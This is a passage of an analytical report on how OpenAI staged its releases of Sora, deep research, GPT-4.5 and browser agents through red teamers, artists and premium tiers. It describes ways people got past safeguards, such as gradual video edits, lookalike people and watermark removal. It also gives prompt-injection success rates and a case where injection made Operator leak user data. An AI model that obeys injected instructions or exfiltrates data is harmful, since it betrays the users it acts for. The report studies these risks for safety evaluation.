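OpenAI took almost ten months to open Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video, and then only to paying subscribers. Microsoft and Google had each opened their chatbots to everyone in about three months. When OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024, it said the model could make clips of up to a minute. It also said it would give access to red teamers, who would look for harms and risks, and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers, who would suggest how to make Sora more useful for their work.

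People without access could only watch the videos Sora made. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman asked people on social media for outlandish ideas that day and had Sora turn them into videos, to show that OpenAI had not hand-picked its examples. OpenAI therefore got much of the publicity of a launch long before it had a product to sell.

### Three reasons for the wait

OpenAI's executives gave several reasons for keeping Sora closed and did not rank them. In March 2024 its technology chief, Mira Murati, said Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E, and that OpenAI wanted to bring the cost down to a similar level. She also mentioned misinformation and bias. Asked about a release before the US elections that November, she said OpenAI would not release anything it did not feel confident about when it came to elections (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation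 is a concern*).

On 31 October a Reddit user asked OpenAI whether computing power or safety was holding Sora up. Kevin Weil, the product chief, answered that OpenAI still had to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right" and add computing power. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* reports that Altman complained in the same session about hard decisions over how to divide the company's computing power among its projects.

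OpenAI had only partly solved each of these problems when it launched Sora on 9 December. *Sora is here* (2024) introduced Sora Turbo, which was much faster than the February version, but OpenAI was still working to make the technology affordable. The company admitted that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions. It also held back the feature that worried it most, uploads of real people.

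Sora launched five weeks after the US election. OpenAI did not say that it had waited for the vote, though Murati's remark makes this plausible. Marketing may better explain the exact date, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora* places the launch in a run of December product announcements.

### What the red teamers found

The fullest record of the closed stage is the *Sora System Card* (2024), which OpenAI published on launch day. In early 2024, red teamers tried a version of the model without the safeguards of a finished product. From September to December, red teamers in nine countries tested the product while OpenAI was still adding safeguards, and they examined more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI thanks 20 of them by name, along with one company, Scale AI.

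Testers found that some fictional and professional settings weakened Sora's filters against sexual content. They also found that a user could start with a video that broke no rule and use Sora's editing tools to alter it step by step until it showed something Sora would have refused to make from a single prompt. A filter that judges each request separately can miss this kind of gradual change. Users could also turn ordinary uploaded pictures into sexual, violent or deceptive material.

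OpenAI says it used these results to add safeguards and to adjust its filters, lists of blocked terms and the thresholds at which it refuses a request. It also applied stricter moderation to uploads that included people. The system card attributes these pre-launch changes to the red teamers' work as a whole and doesn't match each specific fault to its fix.

In an internal test of about 200 forbidden requests for nudity or suggestive content, the finished system stopped 97.59 per cent, so about five got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who tried 30 times would succeed at least once about half the time. The real risk could be lower because OpenAI penalises people who break its rules, or higher because the red teamers learned from refusals which words to avoid. OpenAI published no figure from before the red teamers' work, so outsiders can't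 tell how much that work improved the filters.

### What the artists found

Meanwhile, more than 300 people from over 60 countries were using Sora for creative work. Over nine months they made more than 500,000 requests, an average of roughly 1,700 each, or about six per person per day.

OpenAI built the prompts for its safety tests from what the artists had typed, what the red teamers had tried, and examples that GPT-4 had written. The artists' prompts showed what real projects looked like, which the red teamers' attacks could not. OpenAI also used early users' results for its lists of blocked terms.

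The only specific change that OpenAI traced to the artists loosened a safeguard. By default, Sora put a visible moving watermark on its videos to show viewers that they were AI-generated. After artists explained how the watermark limited what they could do with their videos, OpenAI let paying users download copies without it. Those copies still carried *C2PA metadata*, a standard record of a file's origin that is stored inside the file. OpenAI also kept an internal search tool that could help its staff recognise videos made with Sora.

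The decision is understandable, since a filmmaker can hardly use footage with a logo moving across it. But the watermark was there to protect viewers, and OpenAI had chosen its testers from people who would make videos. An ordinary viewer doesn't see metadata, and anyone who records a video from the screen creates a new file without it. When early testers are a product's own users, testing will produce more evidence of how a safeguard hinders them, as it did with DALL-E 2 and GPT-4's image input, than of harm to strangers.

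The artists also wanted more freedom with sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allowed. OpenAI agreed that a storytelling tool would need that freedom. It also said early use had shown where it needed tighter restrictions, but did not name any that came from the artists' work.

### The artists' protest

On 26 November 2024, 13 days before the launch, some of the artists gave the public access to Sora. They posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" on Hugging Face and published a way to use Sora through its API. People quickly began making and sharing videos.

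The artists were volunteers, and they accused OpenAI, then valued at $157 billion, of exploiting them. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that they wrote that the company had lured them into "art washing", using them to tell the world that Sora was good for artists. They said that OpenAI controlled and approved everything they produced, and that the programme seemed more about advertising than expression and critique.

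OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it set priorities for new features and safeguards. It said that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. It also pointed to the free access it gave artists and promised to keep supporting them through grants and events.

This reply addresses the suggestion that OpenAI had forced anyone to work, but not the charge about publicity. If OpenAI did approve what the artists showed, the public saw only results that suited the company. OpenAI could still learn from the artists in private, and the system card shows that it did. The stage probably served as both publicity and testing, though the testing was rather loose because OpenAI told the artists they did not have to report anything.

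OpenAI shut off the leaked access the same day and temporarily paused access for users while it investigated. It could do this because the artists had leaked access to a hosted service rather than the model's weights, which were what leaked with Stable Diffusion.

### The December launch and the pilot for real people

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans could use Sora from 9 December, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but many could not get in at first because OpenAI rationed capacity. It stopped creating new Sora accounts because of heavy traffic, and Altman blamed "unexpected demand" and warned that it would take a while to give everyone access, according to PCMag's *OpenAI Limits Sora Access After Higher-Than-Expected Demand*. TechRepublic found account creation closed on 10 December and open again by the 16th.

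OpenAI limited one Sora feature to a small group of early testers because it made deepfakes easy to create. Artists valued the feature, which let users start a new video from a photograph or video of a real person. OpenAI applied especially strict moderation to it, banned uploads that showed minors, reminded testers of the rules inside the product, and promised to monitor their use closely. It planned to give more people access as it improved its protections against deepfakes.

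Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only invited testers could make any videos of humans. OpenAI describes a narrower restriction, which applied to uploads. The system card separately explains how Sora handled people whom a user described in words, for instance by removing the names of public figures from prompts.

The pilot was better designed than most of OpenAI's earlier access stages. OpenAI isolated one feature, named the danger and tied wider access to progress against it, although it set no numerical threshold for that progress. It is unclear what the pilot found. When OpenAI released the next version of Sora, it wrote that its safeguards built on lessons from the first version, but it reported no results from the pilot.

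### Sora 2 and the invitations that did not slow it down

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which made more realistic videos with sound, together with a phone app. The app resembled TikTok, with an endless feed of short videos, all generated by Sora. People needed an invitation to use the app.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) listed "limited invitations" as part of a gradual approach to safety. OpenAI also said, according to Search Engine Journal, that invitations ensured people would arrive with friends, which matters for a social app. The company was also watching its computing costs. In its launch announcement, it said its only plan for making money was to eventually let people pay for an extra video when demand exceeded the available computing.

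Invitations passed between friends limit numbers for a while, but they don't screen who joins or what they want to make. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, announced that people had downloaded the app a million times in less than five days, even though users needed an invitation and the app was available only in North America. Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT* quotes the post, in which Peebles also promised "fixes to overmoderation". Some who downloaded the app may still have been waiting for a code, but even if only a tenth had one, Sora 2 would have had more than 300 times as many users within a week as the first version had artists in nine months.

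"We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen," Altman told reporters on 6 October (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*). That same day, six days after the launch, OpenAI gave developers a preview of Sora 2 through its API. When reporters asked how Sora's safeguards would work in the API, Altman did not give a specific answer.

BGR's *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now* reported that OpenAI later dropped the invitation codes in the United States, Canada, Japan and some other places, but only for a "limited time". If the company had been waiting for a safety result, it could have ended the codes for good once it had one. A temporary offer looks more like a promotion, or a way to use spare capacity.

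### Copyrighted characters

Sora 2 opened with an opt-out rule for copyright, which let users make videos of well-known characters unless the owners objected. Users soon made videos of a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that many such videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits, according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025).

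Within days, OpenAI reversed its policy. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule that already applied to people's likenesses. They would be able to specify how Sora could use a character or forbid its use entirely. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

OpenAI probably didn't need a public release to learn about this problem. Altman wrote that the company had discussed it at length before the launch, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* he said it had talked to many rights holders. The strength of people's reactions surprised him. A video of a character felt much more real to them than a still picture, so owners who had put up with images wanted stricter rules for video. OpenAI could probably have learned this by showing the studios a few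 dozen sample videos.

The Decoder argues instead that OpenAI could never have launched Sora if it had accepted full copyright restrictions from the start, because reaching real agreements might have taken years. On this view, the company launched first so that it could negotiate from a stronger position. In December 2025, Disney agreed to a $1 billion deal that would bring more than 200 of its characters to Sora. The deal fits this explanation, but it also fits Altman's claim that many copyright owners were eager to take part once they could set the terms.

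### Real people and the dead

OpenAI was stricter about real people than about cartoon characters. At launch it blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through *cameos*, a feature later renamed *characters*. A person recorded their face and voice for the app, decided who could use them, and could withdraw permission at any time. Sora 2 rejected all video uploads, and any pictures that showed a realistic person. It was also supposed to refuse requests for videos of public figures.

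Cameos produced the clearest example of OpenAI learning from Sora 2's early users. Altman had expected people either to make their likeness public or to keep it private, but many were happy to appear in strangers' jokes as long as they did not seem to say offensive things. Within a week OpenAI let users add written instructions, such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a character always to wear a fedora. By March 2026 users could turn on a setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

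A rule based on consent can't easily cover people who are dead. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that users made what OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., and that the company temporarily blocked videos of him. Users also made outlandish videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers. The launch safeguards evidently did not cover such people or failed to recognise them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from families' estates and an actors' union. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that the company withdraw Sora 2 and accused it of rushing the release to beat competitors.

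Some early users also reportedly got around the rule on likenesses by generating people who looked enough like the target to frighten or threaten someone. Others shared ways to remove the watermark. OpenAI had put it on every video at launch, including those made by paying users, whom it had exempted with the first Sora. Altman said he knew about the removal tools, and Peebles said the team was working on a clearer watermark.

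Before the launch, OpenAI had tested Sora 2 against thousands of hostile prompts from red teamers. The safeguards stopped 98.4 per cent of attempts at sexual content that used someone's likeness. At that rate, if 1,000 of a million users each made ten attempts, about 160 of the 10,000 attempts would still get through. The tests did not measure disrespect towards the dead or the misuse of cartoon characters, which caused most of the public trouble.

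### How the rule on uploads changed

OpenAI returned several times to the feature it had kept for a pilot group in 2024.

| Date | Pictures of real people as a starting point | Pictures of children |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Only for a small group of testers | Not allowed |
| September 2025 | Blocked if the person looked realistic | Tighter limits wherever a minor seemed to appear, including in cameos |
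| March 2026 | Allowed if the user declared that the people had consented | Allowed, with the strictest moderation |

The last version comes from OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, dated 23 March 2026. The company wanted to let people make videos from photographs of family and friends. It placed stricter limits on these videos than on those made with characters, and always watermarked them when they were shared. For Sora videos in general, OpenAI now promised a visible watermark on "many", whereas in September it had promised one on all.

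The new rule relied partly on users to be truthful about consent. Someone making a malicious video of an acquaintance could falsely declare that the acquaintance had agreed, as DALL-E 2 users could after OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading faces. OpenAI's filters were a more serious barrier, and the company wrote that it was allowing more because it kept strengthening them. But it published no error rates for the new feature and cited no findings from the 2024 pilot or from six months of Sora 2. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether better protection justified the change or whether OpenAI mainly wanted to offer users more.

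### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, a day after publishing the new rules, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down.

Cost had been a problem from the start. Altman wrote in October 2025 that people were making far more videos each than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences. In the first days, more than 30 per cent of active users were making videos. Altman was proud of this, but generating so many videos was expensive. He told Stratechery that advertising could not pay for a service in which people made funny clips to send to three friends, so some users would have to pay for what they generated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the need for more computing, to some extent, the "number-one lesson" of the launch.

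OpenAI gave the same reason for the closure, telling CBS News that it constantly had to decide how to divide its computing among research, new products and running existing ones, and was giving priority to the most valuable uses. Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. Altman says in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* that the company had to concentrate its computing and staff on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". "It's always about compute," he said. The Disney partnership ended when the app closed.

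Brockman described the shortage in similar terms in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems.

Competition and falling demand probably made the decision to cut Sora easier. The technology newsletter Sources reported that OpenAI's employees were under great pressure to catch up with Anthropic in coding tools, and that the chips making Sora videos were unavailable for that work. Only seven weeks earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, had praised Sora and hinted at bringing video generation to ChatGPT. CBS News cited a Wall Street Journal report that Sora was losing popularity.

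OpenAI did not cite any safety finding as a reason for closing Sora. According to Business Today's *I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026), Altman said in the same round of interviews that OpenAI had decided against putting Sora into ChatGPT because it might encourage addictive behaviour. He did not give this as a reason for ending the app. After the 2025 launch, he had also said that OpenAI would shut Sora down if it failed to improve people's lives. The Decoder pointed out that he never explained how the company would judge this, and OpenAI did not mention any such test when it announced the closure.

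OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API, so businesses that had built on it could keep using the model for nearly five months longer.

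## Why did the highest-paying subscribers get new features first?

The shortage of computing power that ended Sora also affected how OpenAI released new ChatGPT features. On 5 December 2024, four days before Sora's launch, the company began selling a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* that it cost $200 a month and included unlimited use of OpenAI's most powerful models. The price was ten times that of the Plus subscription. Over the next two years, OpenAI repeatedly released new features to Pro subscribers first.

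A subscription tier rations access through its price, which limits how many people get in, and through a usage cap, which limits how much each of them can use. The fees also help pay for computing. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes a cycle in which wider adoption brings in revenue and feedback, which support further investment.

A company could give Plus subscribers a smaller allowance instead of making them wait, but even that can take a lot of computing power because a cheaper tier usually has far more people in it. Suppose a company has 200,000 subscribers paying $200 a month and 10 million paying $20, and each use of a new feature costs it 50 cents. Giving the first group 100 uses each per month would cost up to $10 million, while giving the second group only ten each could cost up to $50 million. Every subscriber would still be paying at least four times what their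 own uses cost, but the company might not have enough chips to serve them all.

### Deep research

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) called it "very compute intensive" and offered it only to Pro subscribers, who could request 100 reports a month. Plus subscribers got it on 25 February. By 24 April OpenAI had a cheaper version, built on a smaller model, that handled requests once a user had reached their limit on the full version. This let OpenAI raise the total number of reports each user could request and give free users access.

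The table shows the monthly allowances. The amounts in brackets are the subscription price divided by the allowance.

| 2025 | Pro, $200 a month | Plus, $20 a month | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 100 reports ($2.00 each) | None | None |
| 25 February | 120 reports ($1.67 each) | 10 reports ($2.00 each) | None |
| 24 April | 250 reports ($0.80 each) | 25 reports ($0.80 each) | 5 reports |

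OpenAI gave safety as a reason for the delay, as well as cost. It promised to monitor the Pro release and test the agent more rigorously, and expected to admit Plus subscribers in about a month if the agent kept meeting its safety standards. They got access after 23 days.

OpenAI's written rules at the time allowed it to deploy only models that it rated medium risk or lower. It had rated deep research medium risk before the Pro launch, so a worse result in the later tests could in principle have kept the agent from Plus subscribers.

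OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on the day Plus subscribers got access, describes how an outside red teamer used the agent to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. In OpenAI's tests without the new protections, the most successful type of prompt injection attack worked about 4 per cent of the time when it used only text and 19 per cent when it included images. With the protections, those rates fell to 0.5 and 2.6 per cent.

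But OpenAI had trained the agent to resist these attacks before any Pro subscriber used it. During the 23 days, OpenAI had people test the agent further and ran more automated tests "for select risks". It did not say which risks it tested, which results came from this period or what it changed in response, and it credited no finding to Pro subscribers. Safety was therefore part of the reason for deep research's first stage, and OpenAI recorded safety findings, but nothing published connects that stage to a change in the wider release. The delay may still have been useful because it gave OpenAI's testers more time.

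Early subscribers found faults. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary that collects first reactions, describes a user who tried the agent on a specialised field and judged about 10 per cent of the result to be nonsense that a non-expert would not have recognised. Another user, involved in a lawsuit, asked it to argue the other side's case and found that it relied on poor websites that oversimplified the law. OpenAI had warned at launch that the agent might have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours, so these reports mostly confirmed a known weakness. Willison (2025) pointed out that omissions are harder to catch than invented claims, because a reader can check claims against the references but can't use them to find an important fact that the agent's searches missed.

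### What the price of a report shows

Pro and Plus subscribers who used their full allowance each paid $2.00 per report when their plan first got access. From 25 February, Pro subscribers paid slightly less per report. For the higher subscription price, they got earlier access, a larger allowance and the rest of the Pro plan.

These figures are the least that OpenAI could have earned per report. A Pro subscriber who requested only five reports in a month paid $40 for each. The figures also count the whole subscription as payment for deep research, though the same $200 covered other expensive features.

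*We're in Deep Research* quotes a social media post in which Altman boasted that a deep research report delivered "50 cents of compute for 500 dollars of value". At that cost, a full month's allowance would have cost OpenAI $50 for a Pro subscriber (100 reports) and $5 for a Plus subscriber (10 reports), a quarter of each subscription fee. OpenAI could then have served each Plus subscriber at a profit from the first day, so the delay makes sense only if it lacked the chips to serve all of them or had some other reason to wait. But a social media post is weaker evidence than company accounts, and Asymmetric Investing, an investor newsletter, took Altman's remarks on another occasion to mean that OpenAI was losing money on the $200 plan.

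Both could be true. A flat fee attracts the heaviest users, and they use their full allowance. One early subscriber expected to use the month's 100 reports on the first day.

The April change is better evidence that cost mattered. OpenAI had said in February that it would raise the limits once it had a cheaper version, and it did so when that version was ready.

Competition may have affected the timing too. Google had given its own deep research agent to all Gemini Advanced subscribers the week before OpenAI opened its agent to Plus subscribers, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI rolls out deep research to paying ChatGPT users*. *We're in Deep Research* suggests that OpenAI may have rushed the original launch in response to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but stresses that this is unconfirmed. Google now advertises early access as a benefit of AI Ultra, its own expensive tier.

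### GPT-4.5 and the shortage of chips

Two days after Plus subscribers got deep research, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point, as a research preview for Pro subscribers and developers. Quartz reported that Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to include Plus subscribers but was "out of GPUs". He expected to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and give Plus subscribers access then.

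Even with the new chips, OpenAI admitted Plus subscribers over several days. Altman said that opening to everyone at once would have required a very low usage limit, and that he preferred to let people have "real, long conversations", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch*. Any company with limited capacity must either admit everyone and give each person very little, or admit fewer people and give them enough to be useful.

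The price that developers paid gives some idea of what the model cost to run. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported a price of $75 for every million tokens sent to the model and $150 for every million it wrote, 30 and 15 times the prices of OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o. At that rate, a Plus subscriber's $20 would have paid for about 133,000 tokens of answers, or about 100,000 words, without counting the questions. The price presumably included some profit, so the cost could have been lower.

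OpenAI said Plus subscribers had to wait for GPT-4.5 after Pro subscribers got it because the company was short of chips, and it widened access when more arrived. Safety does not explain the delay, since any developer willing to pay by the token could use the model from the first day. In the system card for the launch, OpenAI (2025) reported that its tests had found no significant increase in risk over existing models, and its announcements recorded no safety finding from the Pro stage.

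By August 2025 GPT-4.5 was again available only to Pro subscribers, "due to GPUs", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 five days before that note. A developer that is short of chips may narrow access whenever it needs them for something else, while one that limits access for safety would normally narrow it only after discovering a problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June 2026, as one of several older models that few people still used.

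### Pulse and Altman's September statement

On 21 September 2025 Altman announced that over the next few weeks OpenAI would launch several features that needed a lot of computing. Because of the costs, he wrote, some would start with Pro subscribers and some products would carry extra fees. In the same statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is getting some exciting new features*, he said that OpenAI wanted to learn what was possible when it spent heavily on computing for new ideas, which was a reason to experiment with usefulness rather than safety.

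Four days later OpenAI gave Pro subscribers a preview of Pulse, which researched topics for them overnight and presented summaries the next morning. Altman had not named Pulse, but it fits his description well. Because Pulse does research every night for everyone who has switched it on, it uses computing power even on days when nobody reads the results.

Pulse never reached the cheaper tiers. In June 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Pulse and moving daily updates into scheduled tasks, a simpler feature that Plus subscribers could also use. In August it let free users keep up to three such tasks active, each running no more than once a day. OpenAI may have learned what people wanted from a daily briefing while Pulse was limited to its highest-paying subscribers, but its release notes record only minor faults in Pulse, such as suggestions for projects the user had already finished, and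 no safety finding.

### Does a high price make early access safer?

A high price could help with safety even when a company charges it for other reasons. It reduces the number of users, so staff can investigate a larger share of suspicious activity. Payment also usually ties an account to a customer, as with the GPT-4 API. Someone banned for breaking the rules loses the fee, so repeated attempts cost more than on a free service.

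OpenAI made a related argument in its system card, where it judged deep research a poor tool for mass persuasion because the agent was slow, needed a lot of computing and had low usage caps. A propagandist would probably prefer something cheaper and faster. The argument is sensible, but it depends more on the caps and speed than on the subscription price, and it weakened in April when OpenAI introduced a cheaper version and raised the caps.

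The Pro-only stage mainly meant that the first report cost $200 instead of $20. For someone who wanted many reports, the Pro tier was hardly more of a barrier than the cheaper Plus tier. At launch, 1,000 reports a month would have required ten Pro accounts, costing $2,000. Once Plus subscribers could request ten each, the same number would have required 100 Plus accounts, which would also have cost $2,000 and would probably have been easier for OpenAI to notice.

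That difference would put off a bored teenager, but not a determined attacker. *We're in Deep Research* argues against relying on price as a safeguard, because anyone could pay the $200 and open several accounts if 100 reports were too few. Being able to pay doesn't show what someone intends to do. Price protects least against the gravest dangers, where one person can do enormous harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The $200 is trivial compared with the other expenses of such a project, and 100 reports would be plenty.

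Price also affects what a company can learn. The early users quoted in *We're in Deep Research* asked for reports on cancer cases, state regulations and the economics of an 1890 tariff. Like the "power users" Google recruits, they often know enough to catch a tool's mistakes, unlike a patient with no medical training who reads a confidently worded report about a treatment.

OpenAI's handling of disclosure is the strongest evidence against treating the Pro tier as a safety measure. The company published no system card when it launched deep research. The next day, after criticism, it added a short statement that gave the medium rating and promised a card when Plus subscribers got access. According to *We're in Deep Research*, which had put questions to the company, OpenAI believed it had to publish safety information when it opened a new model to Plus subscribers, free users or developers,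 but not when it opened one only to Pro subscribers. GPT-4.5 fits this rule, since developers got access at launch and its card came out the same day.

Miles Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, agreed that releasing systems gradually was valuable but objected that this did not mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". The objection is fair because, although OpenAI had done its main safety tests before the launch, for more than three weeks anyone in an eligible country could buy access to a model that outsiders had no detailed way to assess. *We're in Deep Research* considered this contrary to the spirit of voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If a company treats an expensive tier as something less than a public release, the model can get less scrutiny without being any less risky.

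### Premium-first launches in 2026

OpenAI has continued to release features to its top tiers first, as several launches in its release notes show. It has also added more top tiers, introducing a $100 version of Pro in April 2026 and a $500 version in September.

| Feature | Opened to Pro | Opened to Plus | Opened to free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances, which answers questions about a user's linked bank accounts | 15 May 2026 | 26 June | 2 October |
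| ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks | 9 July 2026 | Planned for the following days | Not included at launch |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, a model for Work and for the coding agent Codex | 29 September 2026 | Planned to follow | Not included at launch |
| Dots, agents that keep working between conversations | 29 September 2026 | Not included at launch | Not included at launch |

The notes do not give a reason for any of these delays. Computing costs could plausibly explain them for agents that work for hours. But OpenAI did not count subscribers' use of dots against their allowances for the first month, and said it would decide on usage terms afterwards. A company desperately short of chips would be unlikely to do that, so although OpenAI was admitting people gradually, the offer looks more like a promotion or a way to measure demand.

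The $500 plan is a clearer case of commercial rationing. It includes a faster GPT-6 Astra service that other Pro subscribers cannot get even if they buy extra credits. If the cost of each request were the only problem, OpenAI could charge them more credits. It may have too little fast hardware to offer the service more widely, but reserving it also gives people a reason to choose the expensive plan. OpenAI also adjusts its other allowances freely. In September it told subscribers on the $200 Pro plan that it was cutting their Work and Codex allowances. A month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowances on the other two Pro plans.

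Some launches did not give the highest-paying subscribers access first. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October, Plus and Pro subscribers got it on the same day, and free users were due to get a smaller model a day later. For Health, a feature that connects ChatGPT to medical records, OpenAI opened a waitlist in January 2026 to both free users and subscribers, and admitted a small group to learn from them. In July it opened Health to adults in the United States on free and paid plans. It said the feature built on early testers' feedback, but did not mention a specific safety finding.

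Health and Finances both handle sensitive records, but OpenAI chose their first users differently. The Health waitlist could include people who could not afford a subscription. Finances offers help with budgeting and paying off debt, and for its first six weeks it was open only to people paying at least $100 a month for ChatGPT. Few of them are likely to have been struggling to pay their bills, so OpenAI had little chance to see how its advice affected the people a mistake would hurt most.

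## Did paid previews of browser agents make the wider release safer?

Some of the features that AI companies sold first to their highest-paying subscribers were *browser agents*, AI systems that operate a web browser to carry out tasks on the user's behalf, such as ordering groceries or booking a table. OpenAI's agent Operator used a screenshot of the page to choose its next step, clicked, scrolled or typed, and then checked the result in a new screenshot.

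A browser agent may mistakenly buy something or send an email before the user notices, whereas a chatbot's mistakes usually do no harm until someone acts on them.

Prompt injection, in which a model mistakes hidden instructions for its user's, is also more serious for an agent. A hidden instruction might spoil the summary of a chatbot that only summarises pages, but it might make an agent with access to the user's email forward private messages to the attacker. Anthropic adds that any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and that attackers can exploit an agent in many ways if it can fill in forms and download files.

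Four companies opened their agents to invited or high-paying users first.

| Agent | First users | Wider release | Evidence about attacks at the wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, then ChatGPT agent | January 2025: Pro subscribers in the United States | July 2025: Plus and Team subscribers | More resistant than the first Operator, but less resistant to data theft than the second |
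| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | August 2025: 1,000 Max subscribers | December 2025: all paid plans | Success rate down from 8–11% to 1–2% in Anthropic's tests |
| Google's Project Mariner, then Chrome auto browse | December 2024: trusted testers; May 2025: AI Ultra subscribers in the United States | January 2026: the cheaper AI Pro plan in the United States | New safeguards, but no success rate |
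| Perplexity's Comet | July 2025: subscribers to its top tier | October 2025: everyone, free | A weakness that outside researchers had reported |

### What OpenAI knew before it sold Operator

When OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025, it said it was "starting small" to ensure a safe rollout and would extend access to its cheaper plans later. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) adds that earlier testing might have hidden the worst risks, so the company wanted to watch a limited group of real users before a broader release. Outside red teamers in 20 countries had tested the agent on the live internet, where it could do real damage. OpenAI had therefore advised them to avoid harmful tasks, and they sometimes staged attacks using mock websites and emails instead.

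Before the launch, OpenAI tested a version of the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe. In those five, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk twice, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong food. The test covered only 100 tasks, so the true rate of these worse mistakes could plausibly have been from about 2 to 11 per cent.

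OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user to confirm before it sent an email, completed a purchase or did anything else that affected the outside world. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent, which would leave roughly one of the more serious mistakes in every 200 tasks. The two percentages are so close that OpenAI may have counted every request for confirmation as a mistake averted, although a hurried user might approve the wrong order without reading it.

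Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions. On certain sensitive sites, such as email services, *watch mode* paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI collected 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had worked against some earlier version of the model. Without protection, the attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of them. Written instructions to the model reduced this to 47 per cent, and the rate for the final version was 23 per cent, or about seven scenarios. Staff considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. Because OpenAI chose attacks already known to work, these rates measure progress against old attacks and do not estimate the chance that an ordinary web page would hijack the agent.

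A separate monitor checked the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible attack. It caught the one failure among the 31 scenarios that had worried OpenAI's staff and, in a separate test, 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. If a task took 30 screens and the false alarms were independent, the monitor would wrongly pause about one task in ten.

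After red teamers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. This is the clearest case in Operator's record of a finding that led to a change, and it happened before any subscriber had used Operator.

The preview produced at least one finding from an outside researcher. In February 2025 a security researcher paid $200 for a month of ChatGPT Pro to test the agent. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how prompt injection could still get the agent to give away a user's data. The preview made this independent check possible, though other researchers may not have wanted to pay that much.

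### Was ChatGPT agent safer than Operator?

OpenAI first widened access by country. Engadget's *ChatGPT's AI agent Operator is now available for most Pro users* lists Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and Britain among the additions, but people there still needed the Pro plan. In March OpenAI let selected developers use Operator's model through its API. OpenAI warned that developers could run the model outside a browser, where a successful attack might do more damage, and could change its standing instructions, which made jailbreaks easier. The model was also unreliable at general computer tasks, scoring only 38.1 per cent on a standard test of them.

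OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, o3, with extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with deep research and a terminal for running code, and could connect to services such as Google Drive. It went first to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Agent shows that there’s a whole new world of AI security*. Plus subscribers, who paid a tenth of the Pro price, therefore got a browser agent almost six months after Operator's launch.

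OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with both versions of Operator. In this table, higher figures are better.

| Test | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
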